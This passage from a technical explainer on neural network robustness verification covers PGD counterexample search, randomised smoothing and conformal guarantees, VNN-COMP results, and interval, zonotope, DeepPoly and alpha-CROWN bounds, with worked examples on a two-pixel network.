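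In a large network, nobody knows what share of the starts would miss an existing counterexample, so even a long unsuccessful search doesn't prove that none exists. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of CIFAR-10 pictures for vision transformers, which are image networks built from attention layers. Its designers dropped the pictures that were easy to prove robust and those for which PGD found a counterexample in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each, and kept 200 cases. In the 2026 competition, the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123 of them robust and left 77 undecided.

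Designers can also hide counterexamples from PGD on purpose. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark of 60 cases made partly to do this. Alpha-beta-CROWN found counterexamples in 45 of them, while SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that searches only with PGD, found none. On a more ordinary benchmark of CIFAR-100 pictures, SuperSimple found 33 counterexamples, as many as any other tool. PGD is a good way to find the failures of ordinary image networks, but its success there is little evidence that it would find those of a network with unusual slopes.

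### Statistical guarantees

Random testing can support a weaker claim, an upper bound on the share of the box that fails. If a share p of the box consists of counterexamples, N independent uniform draws all pass with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.001 and N = 3,000, this probability is just under 5%. If all 3,000 draws pass, a tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of the box fails.

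Such a statement can be true while the network is unsafe. If the constant in logit B of the two-pixel network is 0.41 instead of 0.3, class A loses by 0.01 at the corner (0.6, 0.4). Only one image in 6,400 is a counterexample, so there is a 63% chance that 3,000 random draws would all pass. The uniform distribution is also the tester's choice, and someone who wants to fool the network would pick an image at that corner instead of drawing at random.

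Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for every image within a certain distance, but it does so for a modified classifier. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each channel, many times over, and returns the class that the original network chooses most often. Suppose the network chooses "cat" for a share p of all noisy copies, with p above one half. If someone alters the picture by a distance d (the square root of the sum of the squared channel changes), the cloud of noisy copies shifts by d. In the worst case the share of "cat" falls to

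Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so within that distance the smoothed classifier always answers "cat".

The tester has to estimate p from samples. Suppose a small first batch of noisy copies suggests "cat", and the network then labels all of 1,000 fresh copies "cat". With 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.993. For σ = 0.25, with channel values scaled from 0 to 1, the guaranteed distance is about 0.62. The corners of a CIFAR-10 box with half-width ε are ε√3,072, or about 55ε, from its centre, so the guarantee covers a box with ε of about 0.011, or 2.8 grey levels.

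The distribution here is that of the noise the tester adds, so the guarantee holds wherever the altered picture comes from. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the sampled copies gave too high an estimate of p. The method works for networks of any design and size because it only needs to run them. But the classifier has to run the network many times for each picture, and the guarantee does not apply to the original network.

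Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about the next image drawn from the same distribution. Suppose a tester draws 999 images at random from a distribution and sorts their margins. The margin of another image from that distribution is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order (ignoring ties), so it has a 10/1,000, or 1%, chance of falling below the tenth lowest of the 999. The tester can therefore state with 99% probability that the next image's margin will be no lower than that tenth-lowest margin.

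This holds for any network and any distribution, but the 99% is an average over repeated draws of both the 999 images and the new one. The guarantee does not apply if the new image comes from a different distribution, such as a night-time scene after daytime calibration, or is chosen because it fools the network. NNV, a verifier developed at Vanderbilt University, includes a conformal method alongside its sound ones. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the conformal method scales better to large networks and inputs but offers "only probabilistic guarantees".

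### A sampling tool among the verifiers

SobolBox, by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, relies on sampling but competes against verifiers that compute sound bounds. It uses a Sobol sequence to spread test points evenly through the box, then runs numerical optimisers on the points with the most extreme outputs to push those outputs further. If it finds a counterexample along the way, it returns "sat". Otherwise it treats the most extreme outputs found as the limits of the output range. If no output within those limits violates the property, it returns "unsat", which in the competition means that no counterexample exists.

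Those limits are an inner bound, so a counterexample could lie just beyond them. The tool's description in Ladner and colleagues acknowledges this, calling the "unsat" answers "high-confidence but unsound".

On some problems the confidence is justified. ACAS Xu is a family of 45 small networks from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for drones, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Of the 186 properties in the 2026 competition, SobolBox reported 115 as proved and found counterexamples to 42, with no penalties for wrong answers. Three other verifiers settled all 186, finding 139 true and 47 false, which confirms that the 115 were correct. SobolBox missed counterexamples to the other five false properties but did not report those properties as proved.

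An earlier tool by the same developer, *BoxRL-NNV* (Das, 2025), used 100 sample points for each ACAS Xu property, followed by a local optimisation from the most promising region. It wrongly reported that property 2 "holds" on networks 4_1 and 5_1. The 2026 competition produced counterexamples for both networks, and SobolBox itself found them in less than half a second.

SobolBox did worse on cGAN, a benchmark of 21 properties. Each network there generates a camera image from five numbers and then estimates the distance to the vehicle in that image. SobolBox declared nine properties proved, one more than any other tool, and found counterexamples to ten. It was penalised on the other two, where other tools had found counterexamples. SobolBox most likely missed these counterexamples and answered "unsat". This is not certain, because the competition also penalises invalid counterexamples and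 the published results don't include the penalised answers. The two errors lost SobolBox 300 points, more than the 190 it earned on the other 19 properties.

This approach depends heavily on the number of inputs. SobolBox received credit for 204 "unsat" answers in the competition, and 203 of them were for networks with at most five inputs. In MetaRoom, a benchmark with colour images of 32 by 56 pixels, it declared none of the 100 properties proved, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 93. It found four of the six known counterexamples there. Sampling can still find a failure when a network has thousands of inputs, but a search that finds none gives little reason to believe that none exist.

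### Searching first and bounding afterwards

Most verifiers both search for counterexamples and bound the outputs, usually searching first. NNV runs the network on a fixed number of samples and stops if one is a counterexample. Otherwise, it bounds the outputs with a coarse method, then with more precise ones as needed. SuperSimple starts with PGD, then tries two bounding methods, the second slower and tighter than the first. Agate, another entrant in 2026, runs its search and its interval calculation in parallel.

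The search for counterexamples comes first because it is fast and because no sound method can prove a false property. Without it, a verifier could spend its whole time limit tightening bounds that can never become positive. On ACAS Xu, alpha-beta-CROWN found its counterexamples in about a third of a second each, while one of its proofs took 12.9 seconds. The search also finds most counterexamples. Across the main part of the 2026 competition, SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as alpha-beta-CROWN, the winner, but completed only 27% as many proofs.

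Samples can also expose mistakes in the bounding program. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, checks whether the values a network produces for sampled inputs fall within the bounds ACT has computed. Any value outside its bounds means the program contains an error.

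## Why are interval bounds wider than the true output range?

The interval rules for affine layers and ReLUs are exact for each unit on its own, so the error arises between layers. The box that one layer passes to the next contains the range of each unit's values but no information about which values occur together.

### The dependency problem

Interval bounds can be wider than the true output range because the interval rules treat repeated copies of a variable as unrelated. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives the example of x − x, where x lies in [0, 1]. The true result is always 0, but the interval rules give [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. This loss of precision is called the dependency problem.

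The same thing happens in the two-pixel network. The unit a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) takes its lowest value, 0.8, only when both pixels are 0.4. The unit a₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) takes its highest value, 0.2, only at the image (0.6, 0.4), where a₁ is 1. No input image produces the pair (0.8, 0.2), but the box for the two units contains it, and the merged margin a₁ − 3a₂ − 0.3 reaches its lower limit of −0.1 there. The pairs that input images do produce form a triangle with corners (0.8, 0), (1.2, 0) and (1, 0.2), which fills half of the box. The margin is at least 0.1 throughout this triangle.

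In a convolutional network, neighbouring units share pixels because their patches overlap. The 2 × 2 edge filter from earlier, which subtracts the left column of a patch from the right column, had the output interval [−32, 32] on an evenly grey patch. Suppose the next layer adds ten neighbouring outputs along a row. Every column except the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, and the true range of the sum is still [−32, 32]. IBP adds the ten intervals and gets [−320, 320].

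*Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) uses the term "wrapping effect" for repeatedly enclosing a non-box set in a box, and says that the bounds become too loose, especially in very deep networks.

### How the widths grow with depth

When all the inputs to a unit have the same radius, the affine rule multiplies that radius by the sum of the absolute values of the unit's weights. For an untrained network, we can calculate the expected value of this sum.

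A standard way to set the starting weights, He initialisation, draws each weight of a unit with n inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The average absolute value of a normal variable with standard deviation σ is σ√(2/π), so the expected sum is

n × √(2/n) × √(2/π) = 2√(n/π) ≈ 1.13√n

A 3 × 3 filter on 64 channels has n = 576 inputs, so it widens the intervals about 27 times.

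The ReLU then halves the interval width on average, as Shi and colleagues show for weights distributed symmetrically around zero. With such weights, an interval [−1, 3] is as likely as its mirror image [−3, 1]. The ReLU turns the first into [0, 3] and the second into [0, 1], so the two widths add up to 4 instead of 8. Each layer and its ReLU together therefore widen the intervals by a factor of about 0.56√n, or 13.5 for the filter above. Five such layers widen them by a factor of about 450,000.

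He initialisation uses the variance 2/n to keep the typical size of the values the same from layer to layer. After five layers, an uncertainty of 0.001 in the input has grown to about 450, although the values are still of ordinary size. Xavier initialisation, another common scheme, has a net factor of √n/4, which Shi and colleagues calculate to be 45.25 for a layer in their experiments with 32,768 inputs.

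### How much of the width is error

A wide interval can still be tight, since the true range may be wide too. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) defines tightness as the true width of an output's range divided by the width that IBP calculates. It is 1 when the interval is exact and close to 0 when the interval is very loose. The sum of ten edge outputs has a tightness of 0.1.

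For a chain of L affine layers with weight matrices W₁, …, W_L and no activation functions, both widths have a formula. If r is the vector of input radii, the output radii are

true range: |W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| r

IBP: |W_L| ⋯ |W₂||W₁| r

Computing the true range means multiplying the matrices first, so positive and negative contributions can cancel, and taking absolute values at the end. IBP takes absolute values in every layer, so these contributions cannot cancel. With two layers, the results agree for every box only if, for each input-output pair, the contributions through all the hidden units have the same sign. With ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, the combined matrix W₂W₁ has 100 entries, but under this condition only 19 of their signs can be chosen freely.

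Random weights are far from meeting this condition. With d hidden units, each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum of d products with random signs, which typically grows like √d, while the sum of their absolute values grows like d. For normally distributed weights, Mao and colleagues derive a tightness of about √(π/(2d)), as a ratio of expected widths. With 500 hidden units this is 0.056, so the interval is about 18 times as wide as the true output range. A ReLU between the two layers raises the tightness by a factor of about √2. Without ReLUs, six layers with at least 500 units each have a tightness of at most 0.056³, or about 0.0002.

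Smaller weights would narrow the intervals and the true ranges by the same factor, so the bounds would be no tighter relative to those ranges. Robustness would be no easier to prove, because the margins would also shrink.

Trained weights are no longer random, so the looseness has to be measured. Mao and colleagues measured the tightness, which is the true output width divided by the interval width, of a four-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 images altered by PGD. It was 0.001 when the alterations were at most 2/255 of the brightness scale and 0.007 at 8/255, so the output intervals were roughly 1,000 and 140 times too wide. These figures are for input boxes so small that no ReLU changes state, which makes the true range easy to calculate. On a smaller network for handwritten digits, an exact solver gave nearly the same tightness for larger boxes, with an average difference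 of at most 0.5% up to a radius of 0.05 and 2.2% at 0.1.

Training on altered pictures differs slightly from ordinary training, and the paper gives no separate figure for a network trained only on unaltered pictures. But in another experiment, PGD training hardly affected tightness for any alteration size from 0.00001 to 0.05. An alteration of 0.00001 barely changes a picture, so ordinary training probably gives bounds about as loose. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) also reports that on ordinarily trained networks, fast approximate methods can verify only a small percentage of the images that resist attack.

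When Mao and colleagues trained the same four-layer design to have narrow interval bounds, its tightness rose to 0.80 and 0.98. So the looseness depends heavily on the weights, which raises the question of whether the right weights would remove it.

### Some network always has nearly exact bounds

Two networks can compute the same function and still have different interval bounds. Consider

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

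The networks 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) compute the same function, which equals 1 when x is at most 0, falls to 0 at x = 1 and stays at 0 for larger x. For x in [0, 2], the true output range is therefore [0, 1]. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives 1 − [0, 2] + [0, 1] = [−1, 2] for the first network. It gives exactly [0, 1] for the second because the outer ReLU receives the interval [−1, 1] and replaces negative values with 0.

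In 2019, Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that a good version exists for every continuous function, up to an error as small as one likes. Let f be a continuous function with one output, defined on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and let δ be any positive number. Then there is a ReLU network N such that for every box B in that set,

[min f(B) + δ, max f(B) − δ] ⊆ N#(B) ⊆ [min f(B) − δ, max f(B) + δ]

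where N#(B) is the interval that IBP calculates for N. When B contains a single image, this says that N differs from f by at most δ. That special case is the classical universal approximation theorem. For larger boxes, the interval's ends are also within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f.

The proof cuts the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a small network for each slice. This network outputs about 0 where f is below the slice and about δ/2 where f is above it, and a final clipping step keeps its interval within [0, δ/2] for every box. For a box B, the slices well below the minimum of f contribute exactly δ/2, and those well above the maximum contribute exactly 0. Only two slices near each end can have loose bounds. Each adds an error of at most δ/2, so the total error at each end is at most δ.

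The function f can be a trained image classifier. The theorem then implies that some other network gives nearly the same logits and has interval bounds almost as tight as the original's exact output range.

Wang and colleagues extended the theorem to the activation functions they call squashable. An activation function is squashable if it can be used to build a function that never decreases and that levels off at a different height on each side. The sigmoid already has this shape, and ReLU qualifies because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 and is flat on both sides. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) extends the result to networks that use floating-point arithmetic.

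### Why nobody can simply build it

Both constructions divide the input space into a grid and build a detector for each of many blocks of grid cells. Splitting the range of each channel of each pixel in a CIFAR-10 image into just two parts gives about 10⁹²⁵ cells, as many as a CIFAR-10 box has corners.

Wang and colleagues show that no construction can be efficient in general. Suppose a fast program could turn any network with outputs between 0 and 1 into one whose interval bounds are within δ of the original's true range. A single IBP pass through the new network would then approximate that range to within δ. As noted earlier, this approximation is both NP-hard and coNP-hard for any δ below 1/2.

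The NP-hardness proof turns a logical formula into a network with one input per variable. The network's maximum is above 1/2 + δ if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and at most 1/2 − δ if none does. Approximating the maximum to within δ would therefore determine whether the formula can be satisfied, which is an NP-complete problem.

This worst-case result rules out a fast method that works for every network. But a network that encodes a difficult formula may have little in common with an image classifier, and training may still produce networks with tight interval bounds for particular tasks.

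### No network is exact on every box

Mirman and colleagues proved a limit that seems to contradict the existence theorem. Their result concerns the points −2, 0 and 2 on a line, labelled −1, 1 and −1. A network classifies a point correctly if its output has the same sign as the label. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so intervals of radius ε around them do not touch if ε is below 1. Mirman and colleagues showed that there is no ReLU network for which IBP can prove the correct sign on all three intervals for every ε below 1.

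Suppose such a network f existed. It would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity f(−1) = f(1) = 0. A more general theorem in the same paper then gives a contradiction. Let S be a non-empty, closed and bounded set of inputs that a ReLU network maps to the same output y, and let H be the smallest box containing S. Then H contains a box M for which the IBP interval contains y, and M does not touch the edges of H in any direction in which H has width.

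Here S consists of −1 and 1, y is 0 and H is [−1, 1]. So there is an interval [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1 for which IBP's output bounds include 0. This interval lies inside [−ε, ε] for some ε below 1, and enlarging the input interval never narrows the bounds. IBP therefore cannot prove that the output is positive on [−ε, ε], even though the output is positive there.

The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which computes 1 − |x|, has the correct sign on all three intervals for every ε below 1. But on [−ε, ε] IBP gives it the bounds [1 − 2ε, 1], which prove the sign only if ε is below 0.5. A steeper network does better. Let

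s(x) = 2 − ReLU(2 − 10 ReLU(x − 0.9))

This function is 0 up to x = 0.9, rises to 2 at x = 1.1 and stays there. The network 1 − s(x) − s(−x) also classifies the three points correctly, and IBP proves the sign of its output on all three intervals for every ε below 0.95. A steeper rise brings this limit arbitrarily close to 1, but by the theorem no network reaches 1.

The two theorems do not conflict because the existence theorem allows a positive error δ. For any fixed radius below 1, the function 1 − |x| is bounded away from zero on all three intervals, so we can choose δ smaller than that bound and the resulting network is provable. As the radius approaches 1, the bound approaches zero, so no single δ is small enough for every radius.

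The theorem of Mirman and colleagues concerns boxes that grow until they almost touch. They present it as an explanation for the gap between the certified and ordinary accuracy of image classifiers, but it does not explain that gap on its own. If there is room between the boxes around images of different classes, as in the three-point example with a radius of 0.9, the theorem does not rule out a network that interval analysis can certify.

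Their second theorem also covers smaller boxes, but only for networks with one hidden layer. It places points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, labels them alternately −1 and 1, and requires the network's output at each point to equal its label. For any radius 0 < α ≤ 1, if there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, IBP cannot prove for any one-hidden-layer ReLU network that the output has the correct sign within α of every point. When α = 0.5, the limit applies from nine points. Networks with one hidden layer can classify any number of these points robustly, so the limit comes from the interval analysis. This is consistent with the existence theorem, whose networks may have more layers.

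### Exact bounds for simple functions

ReLU networks compute continuous piecewise-linear functions. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) show in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that if such a function has one input and never switches between increasing and decreasing, some finite ReLU network computes it with exact interval bounds on every box. The function |x| has no such network, by the theorem of Mirman and colleagues, because it takes the same value at −1 and 1.

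With two inputs, even the larger of two numbers is too hard. The usual network for it is

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

A ReLU network can compute max(x, y) as y + ReLU(x − y). For x and y in [0, 1], the true upper bound is 1, but interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds the two terms separately and gives 1 + 1 = 2. The triangle relaxation, the most precise convex description that treats each ReLU separately, keeps some of the dependency between the terms. It bounds ReLU(x − y) from above by (x − y + 1)/2, so the sum is at most (x + y + 1)/2, which is at most 1.5. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network computes max(x, y) with exact triangle bounds on every box. IBP is less precise, so it cannot be exact on every box either. The theorem does not cover a max-pooling layer with its own interval rule, which gives exact bounds on the maximum of two independent inputs.

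The existence theorem guarantees bounds only to within δ. For example, some ReLU network approximates max(x, y) with an upper bound of at most 1.001 on this box, but its bounds will not be exact on every box.

A similar limit holds for methods that consider many ReLUs together. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that even the most precise convex description of each layer can give arbitrarily loose bounds. For every convex input region with flat faces, such as a box, and every number T, there is a ReLU network whose calculated lower bound is at least T below its true minimum. This result shows that some networks have loose bounds under a given method, whereas the existence theorem shows that a given function can be represented by some network with tight bounds.

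The same paper also shows how to make the bounds exact on any one input region by adding layers that clip the output at its true minimum and maximum. These layers don't change the output for inputs in the region, since it is already within that range. This also works for intervals. If the true range is [l, u], IBP gives exactly [l, u] for the clipped network. But building the clipping layers requires already knowing l and u, which the bounds were meant to find.

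## How do other abstract domains give tighter bounds?

IBP could not prove that the two-pixel network always chooses class A, because its box of hidden values contains a pair, a₁ = 0.8 and a₂ = 0.2, that no image produces. Other abstract domains exclude many such pairs by storing how each unit's value depends on the pixels or on earlier units. Their bounds are usually tighter, but computing them takes more memory and time.

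### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols, which are variables that range from −1 to 1:

v = c + g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₖeₖ

The range of v extends |g₁| + … + |gₖ| to either side of c. Values that contain the same symbol vary together.

The pixels of the two-pixel network vary independently, so each has its own symbol:

x₁ = 0.5 + 0.1e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.1e₂

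An affine layer only adds such expressions and multiplies them by weights, so it introduces no error:

z₁ = 1 + 0.1e₁ + 0.1e₂ and z₂ = 0.1e₁ − 0.1e₂

The ranges of z₁ and z₂ are [0.8, 1.2] and [−0.2, 0.2], as in IBP. But e₂ cancels in their sum, leaving 1 + 0.2e₁, which has the range [0.8, 1.2]. Adding the two intervals instead gives the wider range [0.6, 1.4].

Zonotopes also suit some sets of images that boxes describe badly. The four two-channel images from earlier, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), all lie in the zonotope

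x₁ = 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂ and x₂ = 2 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₃

The output 2x₁ − x₂ is then 0.5e₁ + e₂ − 0.5e₃, which never falls below −2. This proves the property that the box could not. If every channel of a picture rises by the same amount, between 0 and 8 grey levels, a single symbol e is enough, and each channel becomes cᵢ + 4 + 4e, where cᵢ is its original value.

The FGSM attack also moves a picture along a line, by adding a fixed noise pattern multiplied by a number ε. Gehr and colleagues used AI2 to show that FGSM fails for every ε from 0 to 0.3 on one picture of the digit 0 and a network trained to resist attacks.

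### The ReLU rule for zonotopes

A stable ReLU either passes its expression on unchanged or replaces it with 0. An unstable ReLU with input range [l, u] is harder, because its output is not a centre plus multiples of the symbols. The usual rule encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines with the slope

λ = u/(u − l)

The upper line, λ(z − l), joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u) on the graph of the ReLU. Since the ReLU is convex, its graph never rises above this line between them, so ReLU(z) ≤ λ(z − l). The lower line, λz, never exceeds the ReLU because λ lies between 0 and 1, so λz is at most z for positive z and below 0 for negative z.

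The vertical distance between the lines is −λl everywhere. The output therefore differs from the line halfway between them by at most μ = −λl/2, and a new noise symbol can stand for this difference:

a = λz + μ + μe_new

The true difference depends on z, but the rule lets the new symbol vary freely. This is where the zonotope loses precision.

For the second ReLU of the two-pixel network, l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.05. The rule gives

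a₂ = 0.05 + 0.05e₁ − 0.05e₂ + 0.05e₃

The first ReLU is stable, so a₁ equals z₁. The margin is then

a₁ − 3a₂ − 0.3 = 0.55 − 0.05e₁ + 0.25e₂ − 0.15e₃

The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 0.45, so the margin lies in [0.1, 1.0]. The lower bound is exact, and because it is positive, it proves that the network chooses A for every image in the box.

The zonotope's upper limit of 1.0 is looser than IBP's 0.9. The zonotope gives a₂ the range [−0.1, 0.2], which includes negative values that a ReLU never returns. Since both sets of bounds are sound, an analyser can combine the zonotope's lower limit with IBP's upper limit to obtain [0.1, 0.9], the true range.

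AI2 treated ReLU as a general conditional operation, with one case for z ≥ 0 and another for z < 0. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presented DeepZ, an analyser with zonotope rules designed for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh.

A zonotope needs one coefficient for each pair of unit and symbol. There is at least one symbol per varying channel, and every unstable ReLU adds another. For a CIFAR-10 box, a layer of 10,000 units has at least 10,000 × 3,072 (about 31 million) coefficients, while IBP stores 20,000 numbers. Each affine layer also multiplies every symbol's coefficients by the layer's weights, so the calculation takes as much work as thousands of ordinary passes.

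### Linear bounds and back-substitution

A second family of methods bounds each unit's value below and above by affine functions of earlier units, instead of using noise symbols. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced one such method, CROWN. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) developed DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. LeCates and Wu (2026) treat it as equivalent to CROWN in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*.

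The bounds come from the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex region that contains the graph of an unstable ReLU. Three inequalities describe it:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ λ(z − l)

The upper line is the same as in the zonotope rule. DeepPoly keeps only one lower line for each unstable ReLU, because if it kept two, a unit in the next layer that adds up p unstable ReLUs would have 2ᵖ possible lower bounds.

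To bound an output, the method starts from its formula and works backwards, replacing each unit with one of its lines. This is back-substitution. For a lower bound, it uses the lower line where the unit's coefficient is positive and the upper line where the coefficient is negative. In the two-pixel network, a₂ has the coefficient −3 in the margin, and its upper line is

a₂ ≤ 0.5z₂ + 0.1

Substituting this line, and z₁ for a₁, gives

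A − B ≥ z₁ − 3(0.5z₂ + 0.1) − 0.3 = z₁ − 1.5z₂ − 0.6

The affine layer is exact, so x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ can replace z₁ and z₂:

A − B ≥ −0.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 0.6

The pixel intervals enter only at this step. The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, where it is −0.3 + 1 − 0.6 = 0.1, so class A always scores highest. Pixel x₁ raises the margin through z₁ and lowers it through z₂, and here the two effects combine into the single coefficient −0.5. IBP cannot combine them because it inserts intervals at every layer.

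The bound is exact because the margin is lowest where z₂ = 0.2, and the upper line touches the ReLU at that point. If each pixel may differ from 0.5 by up to ε, the zonotope and the linear bounds both give a lower bound of 0.7 − 6ε on the margin, which is its exact minimum. They prove the class for every ε below 0.117, whereas the merged interval calculation proves it only for ε below 0.088.

With more layers, the lines usually touch the ReLUs at different images and the errors add up. In an example from Singh and colleagues, both pixels lie in [−1, 1], and a unit in the second layer computes

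ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Each ReLU outputs a value in [0, 2], so IBP gives the sum an upper bound of 4. Back-substitution replaces the ReLUs with their linear upper bounds, 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. These add up to x₁ + 2, so the sum is at most 3, which is closer to the true maximum of 2.

Lines can also bound curved activation functions. For sigmoid and tanh, DeepPoly uses the chord between the two ends of the curve over the input interval as a lower bound if the curve is concave on the whole interval, and as an upper bound if it is convex. In all other cases, the bound is a line through one end, with the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends.

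### Bounds for the hidden units

The lines for a ReLU depend on its input limits l and u, so an analyser needs bounds for the hidden units before it can bound the outputs. DeepPoly gets these by back-substituting from every hidden unit to the pixels. Singh and colleagues report that this takes on the order of n²L operations per unit in a network with L layers of at most n units. Doing it for all nL units takes about n³L² operations, compared with n²L for IBP.

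Back-substitution takes less computation when IBP supplies some of the bounds. CROWN-IBP uses IBP to bound all hidden units and back-substitutes only from the outputs. Its lines are looser because IBP gives the ReLUs wider input intervals, which make the triangles larger and leave more ReLUs unstable. Luna, a tool by LeCates and Wu, starts with IBP and then runs back-substitution where it can still improve the bounds. It skips the first affine layer, where IBP is already exact, and layers in which IBP finds no unstable ReLU.

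Convolutional layers also increase the memory needed. A filter uses the same weights at every position, so a program can store them once. But the slopes of the ReLU lines differ between positions, so multiplying by them produces a separate set of coefficients for each position. A 32 × 32 grid therefore needs 1,024 sets instead of one. Each set also grows as layers are combined, because two successive filters of width 3 connect each output to 5 inputs along a row.

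### Choosing the lower slope

Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound for an unstable ReLU. The area between this line and the upper line, over the interval [l, u], is

½(u − l)(u − α(u + l))

The area is linear in α, so it is smallest at α = 0 or α = 1. DeepPoly chooses the lower slope that gives the smaller area, which is 0 when u ≤ −l and 1 otherwise. The zonotope rule always uses the lower slope λ.

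A small area does not guarantee a good output bound. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) reports that tighter lines on the activation functions sometimes lead to looser bounds on the output. The two-pixel network shows how much depends on the quantity in question. Suppose a residual connection adds the pixels to the second hidden unit so that an output computes

2a₂ − x₁ + x₂

This equals |x₁ − x₂|, whose true range is [0, 0.2]. With lower slope α, the lower bound is the minimum of (2α − 1)(x₁ − x₂), which is −0.2 × |2α − 1|. Slopes 0 and 1 both give −0.2, while slope 0.5 gives 0, the exact minimum. All three slopes give relaxations with the same area because u = −l.

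α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable numbers and improves them by gradient steps. In this example, the lower bound rises by 0.4 for each unit of α below 0.5. Starting from slope 0 with a step size of 0.25, each step raises α by 0.1, and the fifth reaches the best value. Every slope along the way gives a sound bound, so the program may stop at any time. This matters because, in a deep network, gradient steps may never reach the best slopes. Le and colleagues put the extra cost at one full backward pass per step, with DeepPoly as the special case of no steps.

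The lower slope also affects an output's upper bound when the unit's coefficient is negative, so Luna optimises separate slopes for the lower and upper bounds. In the margin of the two-pixel network, a₂ has the coefficient −3. Any slope α up to 1/3 gives the margin's exact upper limit of 0.9, but above 1/3 the bound loosens to 0.7 + 0.6α, which reaches 1.3 at α = 1.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes α-CROWN as a recursion over layers. The method replaces the ReLUs of the last layer with lines, moves the resulting coefficients back through the affine layer, and applies the bound it already has for the earlier layers. It then picks the slopes that give the highest result.

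The methods compare as follows on the two quantities.

| Method | Margin A − B | \|x₁ − x₂\| |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, merged | [−0.1, 0.9] | [−0.2, 0.6] |
| Zonotope | [0.1, 1.0] | [0, 0.2] |
| DeepPoly | [0.1, 0.9] | [−0.2, 0.2] |
| α-CROWN | [0.1, 0.9] | [0, 0.2] |
| True range | [0.1, 0.9] | [0, 0.2] |

DeepPoly gives a tighter upper bound on the margin, but the zonotope gives a tighter lower bound on |x₁ − x₂|, so neither domain is tighter in every case.

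### ImageStars

An ImageStar keeps all three sides of the triangle, so it needs no choice of slope. It describes a set of images by a centre image c, several generator images v₁, …, vₖ, and linear constraints on the amounts of each generator:

{ c + b₁v₁ + … + bₖvₖ : Pb ≤ q }

A zonotope is the special case in which the only constraints are −1 ≤ bᵢ ≤ 1. The centre and the generators keep the shape of an image, so a convolutional layer can process each of them directly. The verifier NNV uses this representation.

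For an unstable ReLU, the method adds a variable and the three inequalities that define the triangle. It then finds each output limit by solving a linear program, which minimizes or maximizes a linear expression under linear constraints. For the two-pixel margin, this gives [0.1, 0.9]. For |x₁ − x₂|, adding the inequalities a₂ ≥ 0 and a₂ ≥ z₂ gives 2a₂ ≥ z₂, so 2a₂ − z₂ is at least 0.

This also explains why slope 0.5 worked in α-CROWN. The line 0.5z₂ is the average of the two lower sides, 0 and z₂. More generally, if the limits of the hidden units stay fixed, the best slopes give the same output bound as the linear program, by linear programming duality. α-CROWN can approach that bound using matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do well, whereas the linear program for a large network has a variable and three constraints for every unstable ReLU. An analyser may also have to solve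 two such programs for each hidden unit.

ImageStars also have an exact version, which splits the set in two at each unstable ReLU. This is a form of the splitting that complete verifiers use.

### Constraints over several units

Even the full triangle bounds each ReLU separately. In the example with pixels in [−1, 1], the sum ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has a true maximum of 2, but the triangles allow 3. At the image (1, 1), the first ReLU returns 2. The second has input 0 and returns 0, but its triangle allows any output from 0 to 1.

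A joint constraint on both ReLUs removes this error:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ x₁ + 1

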